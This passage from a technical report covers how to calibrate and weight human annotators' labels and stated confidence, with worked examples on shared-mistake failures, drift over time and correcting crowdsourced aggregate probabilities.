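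An overconfident soft label of 0.95 stays at 0.95 when its weight changes. A lower weight reduces its influence only if other labels on similar items can outweigh it.

To test the framework, six students labelled 2,096 social media posts about the war in Ukraine as misinformation or not. Replacing hard labels with soft labels and reliability weights raised a BERT model's macro-F1 from 0.699 to 0.740 (p = 0.008). A Llama model's macro-F1 rose from 0.738 to 0.756, which could easily be chance (p = 0.675).

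It's unclear how much the weights contributed. The six reliability scores ranged only from 0.96 to 1.04, so the most trusted annotator counted about 8% more than the least trusted. Such similar weights probably didn't make a large difference, and the BERT comparison also changed the type of label.

The two parts of the score can also conflict. The student who agreed least with the others was the most consistent on repeated items, while the student who agreed most was the least consistent. Someone who misreads the instructions the same way every time will still be perfectly consistent.

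Cook and colleagues also tried the correction from *Don’t waste a single annotation* on their data. It was the worst method they tested. Compared with uncorrected soft labels, it reduced BERT's macro-F1 from 0.691 to 0.627 and raised ECE from 0.071 to 0.116. They had expected this because their annotators shared few items. Each student shared about 320 items with others, and only two students labelled each shared item. When they disagreed, there was no third label to help determine who was wrong.

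### When agreement is misleading

All these methods can fail if annotators share a mistake. Suppose three radiologists misread the same artefact on 30% of scans and always agree with one another. A fourth reads every scan correctly, so she agrees with them on 70%. Dawid and Skene's method will estimate that the first three are almost 100% accurate and that she is 70% accurate. If all four report certainty on every scan, a correction based on these estimates will keep the confidence of the three overconfident radiologists near 100% and lower that of the only calibrated one to 70%.

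Baba warns in *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing* that most methods of this type often fail when the majority is wrong, as can happen on tasks that need specialist knowledge. One remedy she describes is to take the majority vote on sets of questions, because experts tend to agree on a whole set, whereas people who guess rarely do. This helps when the unreliable workers guess at random, but it would reinforce the three radiologists' shared mistake.

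A few known answers can reveal such a mistake. If ten scans with biopsy results are chosen at random, there is only a 3% chance that none contains the artefact that misleads the three radiologists. This check doesn't work with scans that a project treats as "known" because the experts agreed on them.

On subjective questions, an annotator who disagrees with the majority may simply have different values. *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) groups annotations by the values behind them, for example by clustering the reasons people give. For preference data, it uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model that divides the reward gap by a temperature learned for each group. The model can then predict weaker preferences for one group than for another without treating the smaller group's disagreement as error.

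### Confidence that a map cannot repair

Because recalibration can't add discrimination, its benefit depends on how much someone's confidence already has.

Annotators A, B and C from the start of the report show how much correcting stated confidence can matter. Suppose a developer replaces each confidence level with the share of answers that were right at that level.

| Annotator | Brier score before | Brier score after |
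|---|---|---|
| A | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.00 |

B had the best score before correction and has the worst after it. Correction removes only the miscalibration term of the score, and B's was already zero. C's score falls to zero because the correction can make full use of C's perfect discrimination. (A score of zero is too good to expect in practice, because this example fits the map and tests it on the same twenty answers.)

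Developers can also use the fitted map to decide whether someone's confidence is worth collecting. If b is close to 0, her corrected confidence is nearly the same whatever she reports, so the system could use her overall accuracy and stop asking for her confidence.

### When people change

A map describes how a person answered in the past, so it can become outdated when they gain experience, move to different material or work with a new model that shifts their confidence.

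Raj tested whether people's use of the scale changed over time by fitting the raters' lines on their earlier ratings and predicting the later ones. The gain was 7.55%, compared with 8.58% when the training and test ratings came from random times, so people's use of the scale was fairly stable in PRISM. But no rater had more than 144 ratings, so the result may not apply to a radiologist who uses a system for years.

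*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) updates an estimate of each person's reliability as feedback comes in. An agent learns to play a small version of Pac-Man while trainers tell it whether its moves are right or wrong. It compares this feedback with what it has learned from the game's rewards, which gives it evidence about the trainers' reliability that doesn't depend on whether the trainers agree with each other.

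The researchers simulated eight trainers whose feedback was right between 20% and 90% of the time, and the agent's estimates of their reliability approached the true values. A trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the agent learned to do the opposite of what the less accurate trainer said. The agent learned far less well when the researchers fixed the assumed reliability at 80% for trainers who were much less reliable.

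To allow for changes in a trainer, the method multiplies the weight of past evidence by 0.98 at every update. If the evidence is equally precise at every update, the latest evidence always gets a weight of about 2%, and evidence loses half its influence after about 34 updates. The simulated trainers never changed, so the experiment didn't test how well this works when they do.

Discarding old answers leaves fewer to learn from. If a map uses only the last 50 checked answers and 75% of them were right, the standard error is about six percentage points. Developers can collect more checked answers by mixing in items with known answers throughout a project, but a map that adjusts quickly to real changes will also adjust to chance variation.

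### Correcting the combined answer

Projects usually combine several people's answers before using them, and the combined probability needs its own calibration check. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared combination methods on 39 datasets of human labels. Majority voting was underconfident when the winning answer's share of the vote was used as its probability of being correct, while methods that model the annotators, including Dawid and Skene's, were overconfident.

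Simple arithmetic shows why vote shares are underconfident. Suppose five annotators are each right 80% of the time, make independent errors, and choose between two equally common answers. If four choose "yes", its vote share is 80%. But each "yes" vote multiplies the odds that "yes" is correct by 4, and the one "no" vote divides them by 4, so the odds are 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. As the crowd grows, the winning share settles near 80% on every item, while the majority becomes almost certain to be right. Singer and colleagues prove that, in a large crowd with independent errors, vote shares become calibrated only if the annotators' average accuracy approaches 100%.

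Dawid and Skene's method multiplies the odds, so it double-counts evidence when annotators make the same mistakes. That is a likely reason for its overconfidence, though Singer and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

They tested two corrections, both of which need some items with known answers. One applies temperature scaling to the combined probabilities. The other first averages three sets of probabilities, from majority voting, from Dawid and Skene's method and from the method under correction, and then applies temperature scaling. The idea is that underconfident and overconfident methods will partly offset each other. These are the average calibration errors:

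| Method | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Averaging, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 11.98% | 10.64% | 8.48% |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.58% | 5.88% | 7.17% |
| GLAD, which also models item difficulty | 13.69% | 6.06% | 6.27% |
| CrowdFM, a pretrained neural network | 12.50% | 4.26% | 4.62% |

Averaging helped majority voting, but temperature scaling alone was slightly better for the other methods. One reason may be that temperature scaling cannot change a unanimous vote's share of 100%. Averaging that share with a lower figure from another method makes a correction possible. On the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and ten labels per item, averaging and scaling reduced majority voting's error from 12.31% to 1.92%.

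Correction can also increase error. When Singer and colleagues replaced the human annotators with language models on one dataset, the vote shares were already well calibrated, and temperature scaling raised their error from about 2% to 12%.

Asking for probabilities instead of votes doesn't solve the problem, because even calibrated forecasts usually need extremising after averaging. A short calculation gives the size of the correction. Let f and g be two people's calibrated probabilities for an event, and let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Calibration means that the covariance of f with y equals the variance of f, and the same holds for g. For their average, h, it follows that

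$$\text{Cov}(h,y)-\text{Var}(h)=\frac{\text{Var}(f-g)}{4}$$

If h were calibrated, the left side would be zero, but the right side is zero only if the two people always give the same probability. Otherwise the right side is positive, so the average is too close to the base rate overall. If f and g have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the best linear correction multiplies the average's distance from the base rate by 2/(1 + ρ). With a base rate of 40%, an average of 55% and a correlation of 0.5, the corrected figure is 60%.

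The combined answer therefore needs a second map, which depends on how many people contributed and how much their judgements overlap. Four votes out of five and eight out of ten are both 80%, but with the independent annotators above, the chance that the majority is wrong is 1.5% in the first case and about 0.02% in the second.

The second map also cannot replace the individual ones. Suppose the radiologist who needs a b of 0.37 states 95% and a calibrated colleague states 55%. The average is 75%, and it stays the same if they swap figures. Correcting the radiologist's confidence before averaging gives 65% in the first case and 73% in the second. Without that correction, the second map receives 75% in both cases and must return the same result.
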